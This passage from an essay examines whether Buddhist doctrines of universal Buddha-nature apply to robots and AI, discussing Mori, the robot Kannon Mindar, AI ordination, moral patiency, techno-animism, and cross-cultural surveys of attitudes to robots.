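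But something can be free of delusion without being awake. Jizang argued that plants have no delusion to awaken from, and the same is true of a toaster. Mori's example of the robot looking for a socket is also awkward for his argument, because he described the robot as having a hunger instinct. Yōichirō Miyake, who works on AI for games, agrees with Mori that an AI is liberated from birth, but he describes making a game character as giving it defilements. If engineers can add cravings, only some robots will be free of them.

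### Mindar and the work of a bodhisattva

In 2019 the head priest of Kōdai-ji, a temple in Kyoto, enshrined a robot called Mindar as a form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. Bodhisattvas are beings on the way to Buddhahood who work to liberate everyone else. Gereon Kopf, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, discusses the robot in *Does Artificial Intelligence Have Buddha-nature?* (Buddhistdoor Global). He starts from Mahayana texts in which insentient things are Buddha-nature and become buddhas. If these texts are right, Mindar has Buddha-nature whether or not it is sentient, so Kopf asks to what degree Mindar expresses it.

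Kopf bases his answer on what bodhisattvas do. In the Vimalakīrti Sutra, they turn into food for the hungry and medicine for the sick. In the Lotus Sutra, Kannon takes on whatever form will save a particular listener. Kopf sees no reason why this form should not be a robot. He concludes that if Mindar's presence in the temple helps liberate sentient beings, Mindar is in effect acting as a bodhisattva.

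Mindar does not need to be conscious for this. In a later essay, Buddhistdoor Global's *Sentience and Buddha-Mind*, Kopf says that large language models are insentient and reports that the priest who originated Mindar calls it a "talking buddha statue". Mindar's sermon firmly denies that an AI is selfless in the way that the Buddha is, which is hard to reconcile with Mori's awakened robots.

Kopf's approach can usefully distinguish a robot from a stone, but it does so by their effect on people. Medicine would also pass this test, and a robot whose sermons helped nobody would fail it, however well it was built.

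In *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* (2026), Stefania Travagnin cites Mori's view as one reason to think that an AI could be a *kalyāṇamitra*, a friend who guides someone towards awakening, and not just a useful method. But she also asks why anyone would exchange the silent bodhisattvas of tradition for something more tangible and seemingly easier to control. The historian Jack Meng-Tat Chia is also sceptical in *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith* (2026). Someone could accept all of Mori's claims about Buddha-nature and still share these doubts, because having Buddha-nature does not make something a good teacher.

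### Dōgen's stupas and the ordination of an AI

The Sōtō priest Jundo Cohen justified his plan to ordain an AI system by drawing on *Hotsu mujōshin*, the chapter in which Dōgen defends people who build stupas. In the translation Cohen used, Dōgen argues that if building stupas were "artificial", Buddha-nature would be artificial too. Cohen reasons that building an artificial intelligence is not artificial either, since it is also the activity of the one mind that is all things.

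Cohen accepts that his AI is not conscious as engineers and neuroscientists use the word. He suggests Dōgen might have hesitated to ordain a stone or a lantern because training it would have had little point. Today's machines can bow, chant and give advice, and he doubts Dōgen would have thought less of them for it.

The argument depends partly on the English word "artificial". The term in Dōgen's text is *ui*, "conditioned", which is not limited to man-made things. Dōgen's point counts against turning an AI away only because people made it, but it does not show that an AI can take vows. He attributes the aspiration to the stupa's builder, not to the stupa, so the closest parallel would be to treat the engineers' work as Buddhist practice. Cohen could reply that people don't ordain stupas, since a stupa cannot do what a priest does. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for ordination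 depend on what the AI can do rather than on the Buddha-nature it shares with the stupa.

Korean Buddhists held a ceremony for a humanoid robot named Gabi at Jogyesa, a temple in Seoul, on 6 May 2026. Asia Business Daily (2026) called it an ordination. Cohen corrects this in *Future Rev Emi Jido Has a Korean Friend*, saying that Gabi took part in the ceremony in which laypeople accept five precepts. The usual precepts forbid killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and drinking alcohol. Gabi's version included not rebelling against humans, not deceiving and not overcharging. Precepts are for beings who might break them, so the ceremony, taken literally, does not fit Mori's view that robots are already awakened.

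Buddhists can also welcome AI without mentioning Buddha-nature. *Robo-Monks*, a 2026 essay by melpine, attributes Buddhism's early interest in AI to its teachings on impermanence, non-self, and causes and conditions. It also mentions a Zen centre in New York that held a memorial service for an AI companion.

### Stones, and machines that do not practise

Mori's argument applies to a pebble as well as to a robot. He would not have minded, since he says that robots share in Buddha-nature as rocks and trees do, and his aim was to show that machines are no exception. But the argument therefore gives no reason to treat a robot differently from a pebble, and Moro says that it is hard to tell Mori's attitude to robots from his attitude to pebbles.

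Mori makes an argument more specific to robots when he writes about his contest. According to Kimura, Mori thinks that students absorbed in building a robot forget themselves, so that only the robot is left in their minds. Mori compares this to meditative absorption. He calls the robot a bodhisattva that led the students onto the Buddhist path, and gives this as a reason for saying it has Buddha-nature. A pebble would rarely have this effect, although a violin or a garden might.

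A second objection is that Mori's robots do nothing to become buddhas. Kimura was puzzled that Mori could equate a machine that never practises with Buddhist awakening. Moro sees this as a decisive difference from the Tendai doctrine of grasses and trees, because Annen held that plants aspire and practise for themselves. People who cite that doctrine in support of Mori are therefore citing a different view from his.

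Mori's best defence would be that practice removes defilements and robots have none. This argument is close to the *Thirty-four-item Report*, the medieval Tendai text in which plants have nothing to attain. It is also open to the monk Shōshin's objection about results without causes. Mori could answer that objection for people, because he thinks they have to train. But for robots, he has to treat a state that nobody worked for as the same awakening that people reach through practice.

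Applying Annen's view to robots would have a drawback, because a robot that could practise could also be greedy. Moro points out that if all things are sentient and can aspire to awakening, they also have defilements and would treat other beings as an environment to exploit for their own desires.

### Whether a robot can be wronged

Moro mainly asks whether robots are moral patients, beings that can themselves be wronged. Smashing a robot may wrong its owner, but that does not make the robot a moral patient, and Moro argues that Mori's view does not make it one either. For Mori, only people have defilements and need to train, and respecting robots is part of this training. Moro concludes that the moral patient here is the human being.

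However, Mori also seems to believe that objects deserve respect for their own sake. In a 2018 interview that Moro quotes, he says that the life of the Buddha is present in objects and that objects and people both have dignity. In an earlier book he calls things and people equal. But it is hard to say how anyone could harm a robot that is already perfect and wants nothing. Respect for it might be more like reverence for a statue than concern for an animal.

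One could avoid this problem by counting everything as a moral patient. Moro considers a version of this from deep ecology, the environmental philosophy of Arne Næss, which holds that non-human life has value apart from its usefulness to people. He reports that Migle Laukyte has extended Næss's principles to AI. Næss's "life" already includes rivers and landscapes, so she thinks it can include AI too. She rejects a sharp line between the natural and the artificial, since human breeding has shaped most dogs and nobody excludes dogs for that reason. One of Næss's principles is hard to apply to AI, because it criticises human interference with the non-human world, and people can hardly avoid interfering with something they build.

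Moro objects that if everything is a moral patient, the question is no longer specifically about AI. The best reply is that a river, a dog and a robot could all be moral patients and still each be owed something different. But that reply requires an account of what a robot in particular is owed, and universal Buddha-nature does not help provide one.

Finally, Moro points out that not all Buddhists accept universal Buddha-nature. The Hossō school taught that some sentient beings lack it, and Buddhists outside the Mahayana need not accept the doctrine. Mori could answer that he was explaining his own Buddhism and that a doctrine can be true without being popular. But Moro is thinking of ethical guidelines for many countries. The engineering association IEEE refers to Mori in its guidance on ethical design. Other Buddhists and followers of other religions might see a rule based on his view as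 Mahayana Buddhists imposing their teaching.

### A world with only AI

Moro ends his article with a thought experiment in which all humans, animals and plants disappear and only AI survives. This is less strange in Buddhism than it sounds, because Buddhist cosmology includes a formless realm, whose inhabitants have no bodies, and long ages in which the physical world is destroyed and absent. Annen mentions these ages in his *Private Notes* on plants.

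Moro thinks that Mori's view would be difficult to apply in such a world, because no people would be left for whom respecting robots could be a form of practice. Deep ecology would also be difficult to apply if its aim is to correct the balance between people and nature, because neither would exist. But deep ecologists who criticise human-centred thinking should, if they are consistent, grant that life would still have value without humans and that its richness and diversity should continue. Moro also argues that if the doctrine of grasses and trees treats walls and tiles as sentient, it could treat an immaterial being as sentient too, and a conscious AI would not need a body.

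He concludes that a thorough critique of human-centredness might make AI an ethical subject in its own right, and that deep ecology and the Buddhist doctrine are useful only as tools for such a critique.

The experiment seems to separate two parts of Mori's view. His claim that robots show Buddha-nature in full could still be true after the last human had died, but nothing he says about how to behave towards robots would apply any longer. Annen's view would offer the surviving machines more, since they could themselves aspire to awakening, but someone would first have to show that they can aspire to anything.

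### Could an AI be a sentient being?

Moro had earlier taken the opposite approach in *Can AI be regarded as a sattva?* (2018), keeping the old boundary between sentient beings (*sattva* in Sanskrit) and insentient things and asking which side an AI belongs on. He used the Abhidharma, the systematic philosophy of early Buddhism, which treats consciousness (*vijñāna*) as the mark of life. By his own later summary, he reached no firm conclusion but could not rule out that a computer might acquire a stream of consciousness. If one did, harming it would be wrong in the way that harming an animal is, and even killing AI characters in a game might be an unwholesome act.

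This argument treats a robot differently from a stone, and Buddhists who reject universal Buddha-nature can use it. Accepting it would have large consequences. In *Expanding Sentience*, Simonds (2023) notes that Mahayana Buddhists aim to free all sentient beings from suffering, so a wider definition of "sentient being" would change the scope of that aim.

In *機器之心* ("The Heart of the Machine", 2020), Han Xiao (韓笑) assesses AI from the standpoint of Theravāda, the main Buddhist tradition of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. In Theravāda, a human being consists of five aggregates: body, feeling, perception, mental formations and consciousness. Han argues that AI feels neither pleasure nor pain, lacks compassion, has no continuous stream of consciousness, and cannot produce karma or be reborn. Han therefore calls it a mechanical simulation, but limits this conclusion to the AI of the time.

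AI has become far more capable since then, but that alone does not overturn Han's argument, which is about feeling and karma. Goodman (2021) argues that AI and research on learning in plants raise the possibility of intelligence without consciousness. He says Buddhists might then have to rethink the five aggregates and the line between sentient beings and the "receptacle world" they live in. Tsai (蔡瑞霖, 2025) asks whether humanoid robots with AI could have a place among the six realms of rebirth, and says that people cannot yet clearly classify such machines as agents or hold them responsible.

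In a set of slides, *「AIは悟れるのか」という問いについて考える* ("Thinking About the Question 'Can AI Awaken?'"), Moro questions whether intelligence should matter so much. Buddhist tradition includes gods and dragons that are cleverer than people, and it also honours Cūḍapanthaka, a slow-witted disciple of the Buddha who attained liberation. Moro suggests that an AI might have its own world and way of thinking, which people train it to hide by making it behave like them. He also doubts that AI has to be an individual, since systems that collect personal data everywhere and feed the results back to people are more like an environment. If he is right, such an AI is less like Zhanran's meditating monk than like the maple and the courtyard around him.

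## Whether these doctrines explain Japanese attitudes to robots

Mori respected robots partly because of the Buddhist books and teachers he knew. A much broader claim is that Japanese people in general are at ease with robots because of their country's religious past. The Buddhist version of this claim is that monks taught that grasses, trees and even tiles can be buddhas, the teaching became part of the shared culture, and people who grew up in that culture therefore found robots easy to accept. But the doctrine might have stayed in the monasteries, or it might have spread without changing how people see machines. Japanese people also might not be especially at ease with robots.

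### Buddhism, Shinto and techno-animism

The link between doctrine and attitudes is most direct in the case of Mori himself, who shared his Buddhism with his colleagues. Frederik Schodt (2020), in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, quotes a letter that Mori wrote to the members of the Robotics Society of Japan when he became its chairman in 1987. Mori told them that form comes from emptiness, and that this insight could help them build better robots. Some Japanese engineers therefore encountered Buddhist philosophy in connection with their work, but we cannot tell from this how many were persuaded.

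Other writers make claims about the Japanese population as a whole, and they often give Shinto a larger role than Buddhism. The religion scholar Robert Geraci argued in 2006 that both traditions lend robots a kind of sanctity. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson credits Shinto, in which sacred forces called *kami* fill the world, and concludes that robots count as living things in Shinto. Fabio Gygi points out in *Robot Companions* that Robertson repeats this explanation almost word for word in three articles.

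Techno-animism is the claim that Japanese culture extends the belief in spirits in natural things to technology. Takuji Okuno used the term in 2002, and the anthropologist Anne Allison made it well known in *Millennial Monsters* (2006), a book about Japanese toys and characters. Allison traces techno-animism partly to Shinto and Buddhism and partly to capitalism, in which companies sell goods that seem alive. Moro notes that Allison says she has no interest in treating animism as the eternal essence of Japanese culture. Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok (2013) used the idea to rethink how humans relate to other things. The idea has since reached engineers through the IEEE's guidance on ethical design, which cites Jensen and Blok in a section on Shinto.

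### Noh plays, robot funerals and Mindar

The best evidence that the doctrine spread beyond the monasteries comes from Noh theatre. Rieko Suemitsu (2024), in *能楽における草木成仏思想の展開* ("The Development of the Buddhahood of Grasses and Trees in Noh"), searched the current repertoire for the phrase *sōmoku kokudo shikkai jōbutsu*, "grasses, trees and lands all become buddhas". She found it, or something equivalent, in 29 of 234 plays, about 12%, often at a climax. She also retells a legend about a debate in 963 between Tendai monks and their rivals. As the Tendai monk Ryōgen left, the ox pulling his carriage wrote a poem in its drool, saying that if even grass and trees become buddhas, a being with feelings can take heart.

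So the idea was familiar, but people at the time did not necessarily regard it as a belief that all Japanese shared. One of the 29 plays, *Kasuga Ryūjin*, omits the phrase, although its plants turn into golden "buddha bodies". Suemitsu argues that the playwright Zenchiku left it out deliberately. The play is set at the Kasuga shrine, which was under the influence of a powerful Hossō temple, and the Hossō school rejected the doctrine. A record from 1505 supports her argument. According to it, Zenchiku's son had consulted a court scholar about the same words in another play set at Kasuga, because they were the teaching of a rival school. Actors who worried that the phrase would give offence were treating it as Tendai doctrine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it expressed a national instinct.

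Funerals for robot dogs are the most famous modern evidence. Sony sold its robot dog AIBO from 1999 to 2006 and stopped making replacement parts in 2014. *The Android and the Fax* (Baffelli 2021) reports that a Nichiren temple in Chiba held a funeral for nineteen of them in 2015. The funeral was partly practical, since dogs beyond repair were a source of parts for others. Priests in Japan have held memorial services for objects for centuries, and the philosopher Takeshi Umehara explained the services for needles and dolls by the idea that everything becomes a buddha.

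A funeral shows that owners were attached to their AIBOs, but it is much weaker evidence that they believed the dogs had Buddha-nature, because people can mourn a companion without any theory of what it was. The history of factory robots also suggests a cause other than doctrine. In the early 1980s many factories held consecration ceremonies for their robots, but they dropped the custom as the robots became more numerous. Geraci himself wrote that animism disappeared from the workplace when the robots were no longer new. If the ceremonies had rested on a belief about what robots are, it would be strange for that belief to fade once there were more of them.

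Gygi finds that some of the other examples are misdescribed. Jensen and Blok describe a robot priest from a Yokohama cemetery as wearing Shinto robes, although their evidence goes back to a magazine article entitled "Buddhist Monk Machine". The people behind the machine told a journalist that it never forgot an anniversary and that its services were free. These are good reasons to install a robot, even for someone with no views about spirits.

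Mindar, the robot Kannon at Kōdai-ji, seems a better case because its temple does cite the doctrine. The head priest, Tenshō Gotō, told Baffelli that he regards Mindar as the bodhisattva itself, a view he bases on universal Buddha-nature. Many visitors responded warmly in comments from March to May 2019. Some wrote that the robot seemed alive or looked kind, and some were surprised by their own feelings. Others disliked its voice, could not see it as Kannon, or wanted to ask it questions. The commenters had chosen to attend a sermon and leave a comment, so they are a poor guide to the public. When Baffelli went in January 2020, about ten people came to hear Mindar while crowds of tourists queued for the main temple.

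Gotō also thought that foreign visitors were more critical than Japanese ones, and that some compared the robot to Frankenstein's monster. He attributed the difference to the comics and television Japanese visitors had grown up with, which featured friendly robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon. He used Buddha-nature to explain what Mindar is, not why his audience liked it.

The writers of Mindar's sermon did not rely on the doctrine to win over the audience either. One of them, the Rinzai priest Dōryū Honda, told Schodt that they had struggled to justify letting an android preach. They solved the problem by asking listeners to consider what humans have and robots lack, above all the defilements. If visitors had already assumed that a robot shares their nature, the writers would have had less to justify.

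### Umehara's prehistoric animism

A more ambitious version of the chain begins before Buddhism. From the 1980s, Umehara (1925–2019) argued that the doctrine of grasses and trees grew out of the beliefs of the Jōmon period, when people in Japan lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. In a foreword to the journal *Gaikō* ("Diplomacy"), he says he has become certain that the principle of Japanese culture lies in the phrase about grasses, trees and lands. He is less certain about its origin, writing that Jōmon thought "probably" influenced Buddhism and produced the Tendai teaching of original enlightenment, according to which even minerals are alive and can become buddhas.

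Umehara's 1994 lecture *日本の思想* ("Japanese Thought") explains how he reached this view. The Ainu of Hokkaido and the people of Okinawa took up rice farming late, so he looked for traces of Jōmon religion in their religions. He found two principles there, that humans, animals and plants are equals and that souls travel back and forth between this world and the next. He identified these with the original form of Shinto, and suggested that Shinto had shifted the focus of Buddhism from human beings to nature. He granted that Chinese Buddhists had similar ideas about plants but said that the ideas blossomed in Japan.

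In the foreword, Umehara offers the doctrine as a remedy for the environmental damage that technological civilisation has caused, not as an explanation for a love of machines. Neither text mentions robots, and it was later writers who applied the doctrine to them.

His history is weak in several places. Ainu and Okinawan customs are only indirect evidence for what people believed thousands of years earlier. The concession about China is also more significant than it sounds, because Zhanran had argued that insentient things have Buddha-nature before there was a Tendai school in Japan. Inken Prohl, a scholar of Japanese religion whom Gygi quotes, thinks it "highly improbable" that the ancient Japanese had a belief system that one could usefully call animistic. Environmental historians point out that people in Japan have been altering the landscape since the Jōmon period, so it is hard to speak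 of simple coexistence with nature.

Even the best-known slogan, "mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all become buddhas", is modern. Umehara says in the 1994 lecture that it expresses the medieval teaching, but Moro reports that Mamiko Okada found he had coined the wording himself and that no Buddhist scripture contains an exact equivalent. The phrase in the Noh plays is older. Several plays present it as the Buddha's words, but it comes from the passage that Shōshin's opponents quoted, which is in no surviving sutra. In *Dharma World*, Okada traces the phrase's first appearance to Annen's *Private Notes*. She reads it primarily as a prayer for the wounded and dead in nature, and notes that a great tsunami struck Japan in 869, the year she thinks Annen began the *Notes*. The date is weak evidence, since Annen may have written the work years later. But if she is right about how people used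 the phrase, it has more in common with a memorial service than with a theory of objects.

Fumihiko Sueki, writing in the same issue of Dharma World, supports part of Umehara's claim. He thinks an older Japanese view of nature did lie behind the doctrine. Early texts call people "people grass", and a chronicle describes a time when trees and blades of grass could speak. This would help explain why Japanese monks took such an interest in plants. But Sueki doubts that "animism" is the right word, because people did not regard every natural thing as a spirit. *Kami* came down into particular places. Mount Miwa, for example, was originally sacred because a *kami* descended to it, not because the mountain itself was a *kami*.

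This part of the claim is of limited use for explaining attitudes to robots, because a sense of kinship with plants doesn't obviously extend to machines. Brook Ziporyn, a scholar of Tiantai, also warns in Dharma World against confusing the doctrine with animism. An animist thinks a separate spirit lives in a pebble, whereas on Ziporyn's account of Zhanran, the pebble shows its Buddha-nature in being lifeless. Someone who suspects that a robot has a soul may therefore be an animist, but that suspicion doesn't amount to following the doctrine.

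### An invented tradition

Some historians trace the doctrine to interests and conflicts rather than a feeling for nature. Fabio Rambelli reads the medieval doctrine as serving the power and property of temples. Monasteries owned large estates, and if the land and its trees were sacred, taking timber from them could count as an offence against the buddhas. Ikuo Nakamura suggests that the doctrine may have been a psychological response to clearing forests and killing animals. Both readings allow for sincere belief, but they make it harder to treat the doctrine as evidence that the Japanese have always regarded things gently.

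Moro goes further and calls the modern combination of animism and the doctrine an invented tradition. He relies on the religion scholar Susumu Shimazono, who showed that praise for animism and Jōmon culture grew in the 1980s and early 1990s, when books about Japanese uniqueness and superiority were popular. Gygi connects techno-animism with a government campaign to brand Japan as a robot kingdom. He calls techno-animism "a belief about belief" because it is what scholars think the Japanese think.

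An invented tradition can still influence people. Someone who has heard for forty years that the Japanese see life in everything may come to see life in a robot. But the cause would then be a modern story about the doctrine, which could have had the same effect even if Annen had never written about plants.

Gygi accepts that objects in Japan can seem alive, and he thinks people use particular techniques to make them seem so. For instance, priests consecrate a Buddhist statue by "opening" its eyes, but worshippers don't then expect it to move. In a story set in 1082, a statue of Amida steps down from its altar to join the monk Eikan in walking around it. Eikan stops in astonishment, and the statue looks back and tells him that he is slow. The story would not be worth telling if people expected statues to move. Gygi also points out that people in the West treat a car as if it were alive when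 it breaks down, without believing that it is.

### Experiments and surveys

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people in Japan treat machines differently. The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study. Each participant played a single game for money with either another person or an AI, which the researchers said was being developed to reason much as humans do.

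Some participants played the Trust game, in which the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The other participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each has a selfish reason not to cooperate.

Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI than with people, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. Americans felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine, while people in Japan felt much the same in either case. *Cultural differences in exploitation of artificial agents*, a summary from the lead author's university, LMU, suggests that guilt explains the difference. The researchers had expected people in Japan to exploit the AI too, though perhaps less than Americans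 did.

However, Karpus and colleagues use "culture" to mean only the country where someone lives, so their comparison cannot separate the influence of Buddhism from that of schools, workplaces or television. They also collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and habits may have changed in both countries since then.

Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked about religion in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, which surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants rated how acceptable it was to mistreat a humanoid robot in 13 short scenes, including one in which somebody keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. Japanese participants objected more strongly than US participants, a medium-sized difference of about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.54).

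People who were more religious showed less concern for robots in the United States and more in Japan, but specific values explained the answers better than religiosity did. In the United States, people who placed humans at the centre of the world cared less about robots, while in Japan, people who scored higher on animism cared more.

This supports the last part of the techno-animist chain, but it doesn't show that the doctrine has any influence. Ikari and colleagues measured animism by asking, for example, whether handmade objects acquire part of their maker's soul and whether the ocean is conscious. They left out a set of items on divinity in nature because it was too close to Shinto. Their measures of religiosity covered supernatural beliefs and visits to religious places, counting temples, shrines and churches together. None of these measures shows whether a person accepts, or has even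 heard of, the Buddhahood of grasses and trees. The animism scale also covers whether people feel attached to things as they do to people, so it isn't very surprising that high scorers dislike seeing a robot hurt.

Other results count against a general Japanese love of robots. Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies which found that people in Japan and Korea have more exposure to robots than people in several Western countries, but view them less positively. Years earlier, staff at an American and a Japanese university took tests of unconscious associations. Both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, found that American and Japanese participants made parallel judgments when blaming robots for their choices in moral dilemmas.

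These findings can all be true. A person may feel guilty about cheating a machine without liking machines, and may object to cruelty towards a robot while still blaming it for a bad decision. But if they are all true, "ease with robots" covers several attitudes, and a single ancient cause is less likely to explain them all.

### Exposure, design and empty temples

One alternative explanation is familiarity. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, a review of psychological research, offers history, religion and exposure as explanations of why Asians and Westerners respond differently to robots. It also lists China, Japan and South Korea as the first, second and fourth largest markets for industrial robots. Annen's theory of plants is not needed to explain why Chinese and Korean firms buy robots. Wide use is different from affection, but it gives people practical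 experience, which Karpus and colleagues suggest may be why the Japanese expect less of robots.

Industry and government have also worked to make robots welcome. Baffelli notes that the Japanese government promotes care robots as a way to meet the needs of an ageing society. She prefers the historian Yulia Frumer's explanation, that engineers consciously designed robots to evoke positive cultural associations. On this account, culture still matters because designers chose to draw on it. A friendly robot might remind people of a comic-book hero or a bodhisattva, depending on what its makers intended.

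Ziegler (2026), in *Tempel in Japan kämpften mit KI-Mönchen gegen sinkende Mitgliederzahlen* ("Temples in Japan Fought Falling Membership with AI Monks"), reported in November that temples losing members hope AI monks will make them interesting again. Gotō likewise wanted Mindar to reach younger people. Falling membership explains why a temple would try a robot, whatever its priests think about Buddha-nature, but not why visitors would warm to one.

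Popular fiction is a better candidate, and Gotō's own testimony supports it, but it probably isn't the whole explanation either. Ikari and colleagues accounted for people's exposure to robots and robot-related media, and in Japan animism was still associated with greater concern for robots. A habit of treating objects as companions therefore seems to matter in its own right. People could have picked up that habit from a grandmother who thanked her needles, without learning what Tendai monks taught about trees.
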